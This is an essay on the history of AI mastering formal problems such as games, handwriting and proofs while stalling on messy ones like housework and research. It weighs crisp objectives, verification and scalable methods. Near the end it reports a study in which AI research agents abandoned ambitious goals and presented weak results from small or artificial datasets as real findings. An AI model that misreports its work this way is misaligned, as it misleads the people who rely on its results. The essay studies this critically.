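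Housework was still hard for robots at the end of 2025, even in simulation. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks that required a two-armed robot to move around a home and handle objects over several minutes. The winning team, Larchenko and colleagues, reported in December 2025 that their system scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The system was a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations, and one of its difficulties was recovering from mistakes. If it dropped an object, it could end up in a situation that none of the demonstrations had covered.

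## What did the mastered problems have that the stalled ones lacked?

Machines have mostly mastered formal problems and stalled on messy ones, but there are exceptions. Checkers fits the pattern because it has a complete list of legal moves and a fixed rule for who has won, and so does housework, which has neither. But Go is as formal as checkers, and programs played it badly for almost forty years, while machines learned to read handwriting even though it is messy. A better explanation has to separate the properties that make a problem formal, and also consider what methods researchers had and whether anyone wanted an imperfect program.

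### Five candidate conditions

A problem has a *crisp objective* if a fixed rule can decide whether someone has reached the goal, such as checkmate or a valid proof. It has a *closed world* if people can write down every possible state and what every action does. The simulated table that SHRDLU rearranged was a closed world. A real kitchen is not one, because a chair may be in the way or a plate may break.

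*Easy checking* means that testing an attempt takes little work compared with making it. A precise objective doesn't guarantee this. Whether checkers is a draw under perfect play is a precise question, but checking the answer means repeating much of the computation that found it. Checking is easy in ordinary play, where an attempt is a whole game and anyone can see who won.

A *scalable method* gives better results with more compute or data. *Early usefulness* means a program is worth paying for while it still makes mistakes or leaves much of the work to people. One example is the bank check reader of the 1990s, which handled only half the checks.

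The table scores the mastered and stalled problems. It splits theorem proving into propositional logic and research mathematics because they turned out so differently. It gives an approximate date for the scalable method, since a method can be missing for decades and then appear.

| Problem | Crisp objective | Closed world | Cheap checking | Scalable method | Early usefulness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
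| Checkers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1950s | No | Complete (weakly solved) |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1970s | No | Superhuman |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2006 | No | Superhuman |
| Symbolic integration | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not needed | Yes | Complete in theory |
| Propositional logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Complete |
| Research mathematics | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2020s | Yes | Expert level |
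| Print and handwriting | No | Partly | Partly | About 1989 | Yes | Expert level on many pages |
| Translation | No | No | No | About 1990 | Partly | Useful, not always expert |
| General problem solving | Partly | No | Partly | About 2020 | No | Strong but uneven |
| Conversation | No | No | No | About 2020 | Partly | Fluent but unreliable |
| Housework | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Partly | Poor |

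Several of these scores are open to dispute.

| Disputed entry | Reason for the score |
|---|---|
| Checkers: scalable method | Samuel's learning levelled off, but look-ahead kept gaining from faster machines. |
| All three games: early usefulness | A weak game program does no useful work, though prizes and tournaments gave programmers other reasons to continue. |
| Integration: cheap checking | Differentiating an answer is easy, but a program can fail to recognise that two formulas are equal. |
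| Research mathematics: closed world | The legal steps are known, but a proof may need a concept that nobody has defined. |
| Research mathematics: cheap checking | Software can check a long formal proof in hours, while experts may need months for one on paper. |
| Research mathematics: early usefulness | A prover that usually fails wastes only computing time, and its rare successes are theorems. |
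| Handwriting: closed world | Alphabets and street names are finite, but people shape their letters in endless ways. |
| Handwriting: cheap checking | A person has to label each example once, and a program can then compare any number of readings with the label. |
| Translation: early usefulness | Some readers can use a rough translation, but in the 1960s correcting one cost more than translating from scratch. |
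| General problem solving: crisp objective and cheap checking | Both depend on the particular problem, and a person had to supply the test. |
| Conversation: early usefulness | Imperfect chatbots are useful now, but SHRDLU could discuss only its blocks. |
| Housework: crisp objective | Anyone can see whether a cup is in the cupboard, but no fixed rule defines a tidy room. |
| Housework: scalable method | Robots learn from recorded demonstrations, but a winning score of 26% doesn't show whether more of them would be enough. |
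| Housework: early usefulness | A robot that finishes some chores saves time, but one that drops dishes makes work. |

### Why Go stalled and handwriting didn't

From the start, Go had a clear objective, a world defined entirely by its rules, and results that were easy to check. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay in mastering it, since the Ing Foundation offered large prizes from 1987.

Herbert Simon noted in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that the best chess move is well defined in principle, but a program has to settle for the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation function. That move can be far from the one that wins. Go programs had no approximation as good as counting pieces is in chess, so the exact score at the end of the game gave them almost no help in choosing a move two hundred turns earlier, until random playouts connected early moves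 to final scores.

No formal rule defines what makes a pen stroke a 7, so handwriting researchers used examples instead. Once people had labelled 60,000 digits, a program could automatically measure its error on each one. The labels gave researchers a clear objective for those images, though labels can't settle cases where careful readers disagree. Lists of streets and ZIP codes also narrowed the possible readings of an address.

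Machine translation lacked all three, and for a long time it had no substitute for them. A sentence has many good translations, so a program can't check its work just by comparing it with one of them. Machine translation eventually became useful without a clear objective because programs could learn from translations that people had already produced for other reasons. Later models also learned from ordinary text, which no one had to label.

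### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

Complete mastery means giving the right answer in every case, so it requires a rule that defines the right answer (a crisp objective) and a limited set of cases (a closed world). Expert-level mastery requires neither, as handwriting recognition shows.

A clearly defined objective seems close to necessary for going far beyond human experts and being able to prove it. Chess and Go programs could surpass every human teacher because the rules determined who won. A machine that learns to read from human labels can make fewer mistakes than a tired clerk, but it would be hard to show that it reads better than the most careful people, because their readings are the standard.

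A scalable method isn't necessary either. Symbolic integration and propositional logic each had an exact procedure from mathematics, and more compute only made it faster. In the other mastered problems, expert performance came after researchers had a method that improved with compute or data.

This condition is circular if "scalable" just means that the method eventually succeeded. Researchers have to be able to measure scalability beforehand, and in games they did. Ken Thompson ran his experiments with Belle fifteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and Crazy Stone's gains from extra time were measured ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Even a measured improvement can stop, though, as it did with Samuel's signature tables.

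None of the games had to be useful early on to be mastered. Early usefulness probably did speed up the mastery of reading, because the Postal Service and banks kept paying for better machines. Checkers had no such customers to keep research going during the decades when people believed Samuel had solved it.

The dates only weakly support the expectation that clear objectives, closed worlds and easy checking also speed up progress by letting a program practise without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. Propositional logic took about three years and integration about ten, but chess took forty, about as long as machines needed to progress from reading typed characters to reading handwritten envelopes.

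### What people could see at the time

By 1965 anyone could see which problems had exact rules. Dreyfus based his classification partly on this, and concluded that researchers could program only two of his four types of activity. He thought the other two would need an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example. He was wrong about chess and Go because he misjudged the methods that programs would later have, not the rules of the games.

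Shannon made a better guess about what was missing. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes his remark that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, one whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This is a fair description of a large neural network, in which a single weight usually has no obvious meaning. But these networks run on ordinary digital computers, so the program was new rather than the machine. A reader in the 1960s could not have worked out from Shannon's remark whether such a program was ten years away or fifty.

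### Well-structured problems

Simon's 1973 paper tried to say exactly what separates problems like chess from problems like designing a house. He collected six requirements that people had proposed for a *well-structured* problem:

1. There is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A *problem space* can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
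3. It can also represent every move the solver might make or consider.
4. It can represent everything the solver might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves the real world, the description of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem cover a clear objective, a closed world and, in part, solutions that are easy to check. Simon then argued that even the standard examples fail these criteria. Someone proving a theorem may bring in an analogy or a diagram from outside the original problem space, as people do when they count colours on the checkerboard with two missing corners. Chess is well structured while a player considers one move, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

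Designing a house seems to fail the same requirements, since nobody can list every possible house or define the best one. Architects manage it by dividing the work. Designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside, for instance, is a well-structured problem. Solving it may bring new requirements to mind, which the architect then works on. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that the only real difference might be how much knowledge is relevant. He saw no reason to think that AI would need concepts nobody had yet invented.

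He was largely right about knowledge. Translation and conversation need far more of it than checkers does, and they improved greatly when models began to learn it from text. He was less right about methods. He imagined something like the General Problem Solver with a very large memory, but the programs that succeeded learned their own ways of representing knowledge. Learning programs already existed in 1973, so arguably the necessary concepts weren't entirely new.

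Rittel and Webber, two professors at Berkeley, objected strongly to this optimism in the same year. Their *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) argued that problems of social policy are "wicked", meaning that nobody can describe them definitively. It also argued that there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. Dividing a housing policy into smaller parts doesn't help if people disagree about what would be fair in each part.

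The objection limits Simon's general claim, but it is weaker for the stalled problems in the table. People may argue about which of two translations is better, but they usually agree that "maritime piglets" is wrong for guinea pigs. This rough agreement may be why programs could learn translation from examples even though no one had defined what makes a translation good.

### The bitter lesson

Simon looked for the difference in the problems themselves, while *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks for it in the methods. Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks researchers repeatedly make the mistake of planning as if the available compute will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more compute overtakes them. The lesson is bitter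 because the winning method is usually one they had considered crude. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" uses chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples of computation beating built-in human knowledge. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more computation beat entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Speech is a useful example alongside the games because, like handwriting, it has no formal rule for a correct answer.

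Much of the history of chess fits Sutton's account. Full-width search beat the plausible-move generators, and Stockfish's developers later replaced their hand-written evaluation with a learned one. Checkers fits less well, since Chinook's programmers tried automatic learning and got better results by setting the weights themselves. Symbolic integration moved in the opposite direction, from search to knowledge. Slagle's program searched, Moses's contained more knowledge and searched less, and Risch's procedure came from a theorem. MIT lecture slides on this history and on the chemistry program DENDRAL give nearly the opposite lesson to Sutton's, that someone who knows where to look doesn't have to search. Sutton's lesson seems to apply best where people can't find an exact theory of the problem.

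The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, objecting in *A Better Lesson* that people were still supplying the knowledge, only in a different place. They design a convolutional network to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and they label the training examples.

The handwriting experiments test this disagreement well. The support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images, but it came close to the accuracy of the convolutional network LeNet-5 by using much more computation. Computation could therefore replace most of what people had built into the network, as Sutton would expect, but it took the sort of heavy computation that Brooks worried about. Both programs still needed labels to learn from.

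*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) raises an objection that bears more directly on the stalled problems. In all of Sutton's examples, people could easily measure success and represent the problem as data. A chess program that wins in a strange way has still won. But most companies struggle to define good work, and any measure they choose encourages people to game it. If this is right, a scalable method needs something to optimise, and Sutton left out this requirement because all his examples met it.

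The same article offers Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton, because its neural network is hundreds of times smaller than those of its rival Leela. This is less convincing, since Stockfish's network is small so that the program can search more positions, which is still a way of using compute.

### The argument from verification

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made the ease of checking into a general rule. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

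- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the result of the check closely reflects the real quality of the solution;
- it's possible to rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

A neural network learns most when it can make many attempts and get clear feedback on each one. Some tasks don't allow this. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

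Wei also points out that people can prepare in advance to make a task easier to check. A contest problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and test cases can check a program much faster than a person reading the code. This helps explain why handwriting recognition was mastered, because a collection of labelled digits is an answer key. Formal definitions in Lean similarly made research mathematics easier to check.

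Verification alone doesn't explain when programs mastered Go, because the result of a game was just as easy to check in 1970 as in 2016. Wei's rule is about training, so it can explain why programs improved so fast once researchers could train large networks by self-play, but no one could have used it to predict when that would be.

The rule's main weakness is its condition that the task be solvable. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes a fraction of a second, but finding it is practically impossible. A defender of the rule can always attribute such a failure to the task, which makes the rule hard to refute. Wei's main evidence also has a gap, because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. He observes that AI has solved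 most of the benchmarks people have proposed and that most are easy to verify, but also that other kinds of benchmark would struggle to become popular.

A measurable goal was not enough for success in one recent experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars of computing for experiments. Part of the difficulty may be that testing each idea means training a model, which is slow and expensive even though the final score is a number.

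Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They base this partly on a study that two of them helped to lead, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For each of two unpublished research papers, the study gave an AI agent the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

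The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings.

The agents' use of AI reviewers complicates the argument from verification. The agents regularly sent them drafts, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. They had a fairly good check, but they couldn't come up with a better approach when the first one failed. Go programmers before 2006 were in a similar position, since they could always tell when their programs had lost.

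Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways. A study at a single date also can't show that a gap is growing. Translation and conversation were once standard examples of open-ended tasks, and both improved enormously without an exact test.

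### How far to trust the comparison

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is a simple yes or no. Checkers, chess and Go also count as little more than one case, because their scores differ only in the date of a scalable method. The conditions tend to occur together too, since a problem with exact rules and a closed world is usually easy to check.

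Hindsight affects both the cases and the conditions. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that historians of science usually start with the ideas that won and work backward, adding a few dead ends to fill out the story. The table has the same bias. It includes the famous failures, but many early programs disappeared without anyone recording why, and some of them may have met every condition. It is also easier to call a method scalable after seeing how far it went.

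The problems also changed. "Reading" meant typed characters in the 1950s, ZIP codes in the 1980s and eighteenth-century letters in 2025. Theorem proving began with propositional logic and moved on to research mathematics. In MIT's account of integration, the problem's character changed as people learned more about it. This makes the mastered problems look more alike than they were, because researchers often succeeded by finding an exactly definable part of a larger problem, then treated that success as mastery of the whole problem.

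Simon went further and wrote that there are hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has prepared for a problem solver. If he was right, the research that led to mastery sometimes produced a clear objective rather than starting with one. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement in 1859, but a computer could not have checked a proof of it until mathematicians had spent years defining the zeta function and much else in Lean.

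## Did methods built for these problems carry over to others?

Early AI researchers expected mastery of chess to bring much more than a strong chess program. In a 1958 paper on their chess program, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), reports that Simon was still making this claim in 1973. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall the first researchers' belief that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them.

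In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that people generally think chess requires thinking, so a good chess program would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking". He also hoped that work on chess would help with more important problems, such as translation. Methods developed for chess could carry over in this way even if chess had nothing to do with the core of intelligence.

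Strength at chess is some evidence of wider ability in a person, because people learn the game with the same mind they use for everything else. Even in people the link is loose, since Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. A program's strength at chess may not be evidence of wider ability at all, because if it is possible to win without general principles, programmers who want to win will probably find a way to do so.

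People could still easily read thought into Deep Blue's moves. During the 1997 match, it made an illogical sacrifice, and Kasparov could not tell whether a person had intervened or the machine had shown ingenuity. The magazine Distillations reports that this doubt unsettled him and contributed to his losing blunder. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, revealed much later that the sacrifice was a glitch.

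### Racing fruit flies

A more modest argument for chess compared it to the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Geneticists use fruit flies to study inheritance because they are convenient, not because they are important in themselves. The flies breed in two weeks, and thousands fit in a bottle. Chess was similarly inexpensive and convenient, and experiments on it might reveal something general. John McCarthy credited the comparison to the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), he guessed that Kronrod had used it in the mid-1960s to placate physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match.

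McCarthy thought these methods had mostly failed to carry over to other problems. In 1989 he complained that computer chess had attracted sportsmen and businessmen, and that neither group had much reason to publish how their programs worked. A month after Kasparov's defeat, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for races: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

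One of his examples was a chess ending from a 1974 dissertation by Hans Berliner. White's king has to walk around a wall of pawns and capture a black pawn. Black's king must stay on one of eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. A person can treat all of Black's moves among those squares as the same, see that none interferes with the walk, and find the plan without working through the moves. The walk takes at most ten moves, and starting White's king four moves further away would make the plan no harder to find. The programs at the 1989 computer championship instead solved the problem by searching, which took three to twenty seconds.

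McCarthy named three abilities that chess programs lacked and that he thought harder problems would require:

- choosing a few promising moves to examine, which early programs did and later ones gave up;
- rejecting a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position, which an early Soviet program could do;
- dividing a position into parts, analysing each and then considering how they interact.

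To illustrate the last, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs would face too many moves to search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

McCarthy's diagnosis was partly right. AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish and still beat it, because its network picked out the promising moves. This saved computation only during the game, and training took an enormous amount. But McCarthy also wrote that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo's programmers never wrote a procedure to do this. Its networks may have learned something equivalent from examples, but the programmers didn't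 need a theory of how people do it.

Ensmenger makes the stronger accusation that brute-force chess distracted researchers from more general and productive methods. Full-width search improved with every new computer, so its users could show measurable progress each year, which few other AI researchers could. This explains its appeal, but it is hard to know what they would otherwise have discovered. Chess was not always a good way to get funding. McCarthy recalled telling a manager at the American defence research agency in the 1970s that a student's program for finding checkmates had helped with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

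By 1990 some of the chess programmers agreed with McCarthy. Ken Thompson, who had built Belle, mentioned the hope that Go would become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed" in his preface to a collection of papers on computer chess and Go (Thompson, 1990). The book's editors expected Go to need a more knowledge-based approach. It turned out to need better search and learning, so work on Go produced methods that also worked on other problems.

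### Methods that stayed with their problems

The endgame tables that Schaeffer's team built for checkers are of no use in chess, or even in checkers with slightly different rules. But the procedure for making such tables also works for other games in which captures keep reducing the number of pieces, though not for Othello.

Deep Blue's chips had the moves of the chess pieces and the features used to evaluate positions built into their circuits. Their design carried over from Belle, an earlier chess machine, but chips of this kind can't play Go or plan a delivery route. The IBM supercomputer that controlled them was an ordinary commercial product with many other uses.

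In 1981 Michael Karr devised a method similar to Risch's for finding formulas for sums, and parts of Risch's theory help to solve some differential equations. But Risch's procedure depends on how functions behave under differentiation, so it doesn't help with problems about prime numbers or the meaning of a sentence. More of the earlier heuristic work was reused. Moses's integrator became part of Macsyma, a general algebra system that scientists used for many other calculations.

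These methods were powerful because they exploited facts about one problem. Alpha-beta search, by contrast, requires only that two players alternate and that one's gain is the other's loss, so it worked for checkers, chess and Othello.

### From checkers to temporal-difference learning

Samuel's learning method outlasted his checkers program. Its key step was to compare the score of a position with the score the program obtained a turn later. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of this idea. He thought nobody understood why the idea worked, since researchers had studied it only as part of larger systems. He therefore studied it on its own, as a general method of prediction.

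His example was a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather. A *temporal-difference* method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's is available. If $P_t$ is the prediction at time $t$ and $w$ stands for the adjustable weights, the simplest version changes them by

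$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\,\nabla_w P_t,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\nabla_w P_t$ gives the effect of each weight on the prediction. After the last prediction, the actual outcome $z$ takes the place of $P_{t+1}$.

That last step replaces Samuel's safeguard, for which he had to fix the value of the pieces himself. The chain of predictions ends in a real result, which will usually differ from a constant prediction.

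The total error is also just the sum of the changes along the way:

$$z - P_t = (P_{t+1} - P_t) + (P_{t+2} - P_{t+1}) + \dots + (z - P_m),$$

where $P_m$ is the last prediction. If the forecasts are 50%, 75% and 60%, and then it rains, the changes are +25, −15 and +40, which add up to the first forecast's error of 50 points. Sutton used this to prove that, for predictions that are weighted sums, one temporal-difference method makes exactly the same total changes as a standard method that waits for the outcome. It can do so a step at a time, without storing every earlier prediction.

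Other versions give more weight to recent predictions and can learn more from the same experience. Suppose a checkers program reaches an unfamiliar position, then moves into one from which it has lost nine times out of ten, but wins by luck. A method that learns only from the result will rate the unfamiliar position as good, while a temporal-difference method will lower its rating because it led to a position that usually loses.

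Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined Sutton's rule with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play backgammon. The rule determined which earlier positions to credit, and gradient descent determined which weights to change. By the mid-1990s, TD-Gammon played almost as well as the best humans. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto the Turing Award, says reinforcement-learning algorithms also provide the best explanations of many findings about dopamine in the brain.

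Reinforcement learning grew partly out of Samuel's checkers program and partly out of psychology. According to ACM, Barto and Sutton started from psychology in the early 1980s, after decades of little progress on Samuel's approach. Sutton had already used similar ideas to model how animals learn to associate events.

### From digits to photographs and Go boards

Convolutional networks carried over more directly. Researchers adopted the layers of small learned filters that slide across an image, which LeCun's group had used on ZIP codes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained such a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its top five predictions missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry in that year's competition. The network had about 60 million weights, a thousand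 times as many as LeNet-5.

Four years later, AlphaGo used convolutional networks to read the Go board. These networks suit digits, photographs and Go because a pattern that matters in one part of an image or board usually matters in another. Work on digit reading therefore contributed much more to Go than chess programs' evaluation functions did.

### Self-play and search without an opponent

DeepMind soon applied AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search to problems that aren't games. The textbook method for multiplying a pair of 2 × 2 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's program AlphaTensor searched for better methods by playing a single-player game. Each move added one multiplication,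 the game ended when the steps gave the right product, and fewer moves earned a higher score. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaTensor had no opponent, so "self-play" describes it only loosely. But it kept the earlier methods' cycle, in which a network guides a search and then learns from what the search finds. AlphaProof used the same cycle to look for proofs in Lean.

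In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, a commentary on AlphaZero, Kasparov suggested that its approach might work in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". A program can use the rules of Go or arithmetic to generate endless examples with reliable results, but it can't discover a drug's side effects by playing against itself. For real-world problems, a good simulator can sometimes supply some of the missing examples. ACM cites a robot hand that did all its reinforcement learning in simulation and then manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

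### Learning from checked answers

Language models now learn in a related way. A model first learns to predict text, then practises on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the program compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs the model's code on tests. The human feedback that helped to train the original ChatGPT instead taught the model to produce answers that people preferred.

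In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training. Its model wrote several attempts at each problem, and each attempt $i$ received a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct final answer. The training program then calculated

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and made the text of an attempt more probable if $A_i$ was positive and less probable if it was negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems that it can already solve some of the time.

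One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to this training, without first learning from worked solutions. Its success rate on a single attempt at problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer and it began to go back over its own steps, although nobody had taught it how to reason. The small model trained on integrals checked by SymPy learned in a similar way.

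The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* traces both AlphaGo and these reasoning models to Barto and Sutton's work. That is fair for the general framework, in which a program tries things and learns from rewards, but the methods differ more in their details. DeepSeek's method compares attempts with one another instead of learning to evaluate half-finished ones, so it doesn't use Samuel's comparison with later positions. DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo but abandoned it, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and the company had trouble training a network to judge partial solutions. AlphaProof, which does use tree search, is much closer to the Go programs.

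### Dreyfus's objection and what remains of it

Hubert Dreyfus never thought that success at games or logic puzzles revealed much about intelligence in general. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart describe two rival approaches in early AI. Newell and Simon led one, which used explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its supporters expected a large enough system of this kind to be capable of general intelligence. Frank Rosenblatt led the other, which trained simple neural networks called perceptrons. Each approach could solve some easy problems, but critics of each said there was no reason to expect its methods to extend to the complexity of the real world.

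By 1970 the symbolic approach had nearly all the money and students. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think its early results impressed people because researchers assumed, without good reason, that thinking was separate from recognising patterns and mattered more. Symbolic programs proved theorems with relatively little effort, while a perceptron needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, so researchers concluded that symbolic programs were ahead on the important part of intelligence.

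The later history of these methods mostly supports the Dreyfus brothers. Image recognition, Go and language models all came to depend on trained neural networks, and none of them developed from the Logic Theorist or the General Problem Solver. The early successes of those two programs were not evidence that symbolic programs were on a path to general intelligence.

Work on narrow problems was still useful, and so were the explicit rules. Samuel found his learning method by working on checkers, and LeCun's group developed theirs on ZIP codes. Symbolic software is still used alongside neural networks, though usually for a different job from the one its inventors had in mind. SymPy differentiates formulas and Lean's kernel checks proofs, both by fixed rules. Both can be used to check a neural network's answer without having to find the answer themselves.

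## How wrong were the forecasts of when these problems would be mastered?

The two best-known forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that computers might need a hundred years to master Go, and they did it in nineteen.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

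Simon spoke at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, in a talk he had written with Allen Newell. They published it early in 1958. The blog Conversable Economist reprints its four predictions, each with a limit of ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable.
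- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements".

Only the first two forecasts are precise enough to date. Critics can always disagree about music, and almost any theory in psychology could count as a qualitative statement. Even the theorem forecast has no single date. EQP settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but people had posed the problem and supplied a key step. If that result isn't important enough to count, the date is 2026, when AI systems settled several famous problems.

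In August 1968, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh, and remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet £500 against it and that Donald Michie took half of McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki joined them later. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, 4½–1½. He lost to the machine Deep Thought in December 1989, four games to none.

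In 1973, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right, with about a year to spare. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. Levy was an International Master himself, so his defeat in 1989 is a fair date for when machines reached that level.

Hut's remark about Go appeared in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, was far more optimistic. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years.

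The last column of the table divides the actual time by the predicted time, so a ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic.

| Forecast | Claim | Predicted years | Actual years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 10 | 39 (Robbins) or 69 (2026 results) | 3.9 or 6.9 |
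| McCarthy and Michie, 1968 | A program will beat Levy | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Levy, 1973 | No program will be an International Master before 2000 | At least 27 | 16 | At most 0.6 |
| Hut, 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | 100 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Hsu, 2007 | A champion-level Go machine can be built | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

For chess the ratio is 40/10 = 4, and for Go it is 19/100 = 0.19. Hut was too pessimistic by a factor of 1/0.19, or about 5.3, a somewhat larger error than Simon's. Averaging the two ratios would hide both errors, because their geometric mean is 0.87, close to the 1 of a perfect forecast.

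The ratios are approximate. Simon's ratio rises to nearly 5 if chess mastery dates from the mid-2000s rather than from Deep Blue's win. Hut told a reporter only that Go "may" take a century. In 2016 the same reporter asked him about the forecast again, and Hut replied that he had been "way off, clearly", according to an article reprinted in the Deccan Herald.

Some forecasts can't be scored. The scholar who hoped in 1968 that computers would soon scan whole books, for example, didn't say how many years it would take. Machines reached expert level at reading clean print in the 1990s, about 25 years later, and at reading some old English handwriting in 2025, 57 years later.

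People can also misread a forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a machine would beat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". They noted in the question that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. The question was about learning from few examples, so researchers who gave distant dates were not overlooking AlphaGo's victory that March, and AlphaGo's wins don't show whether their forecasts were right.

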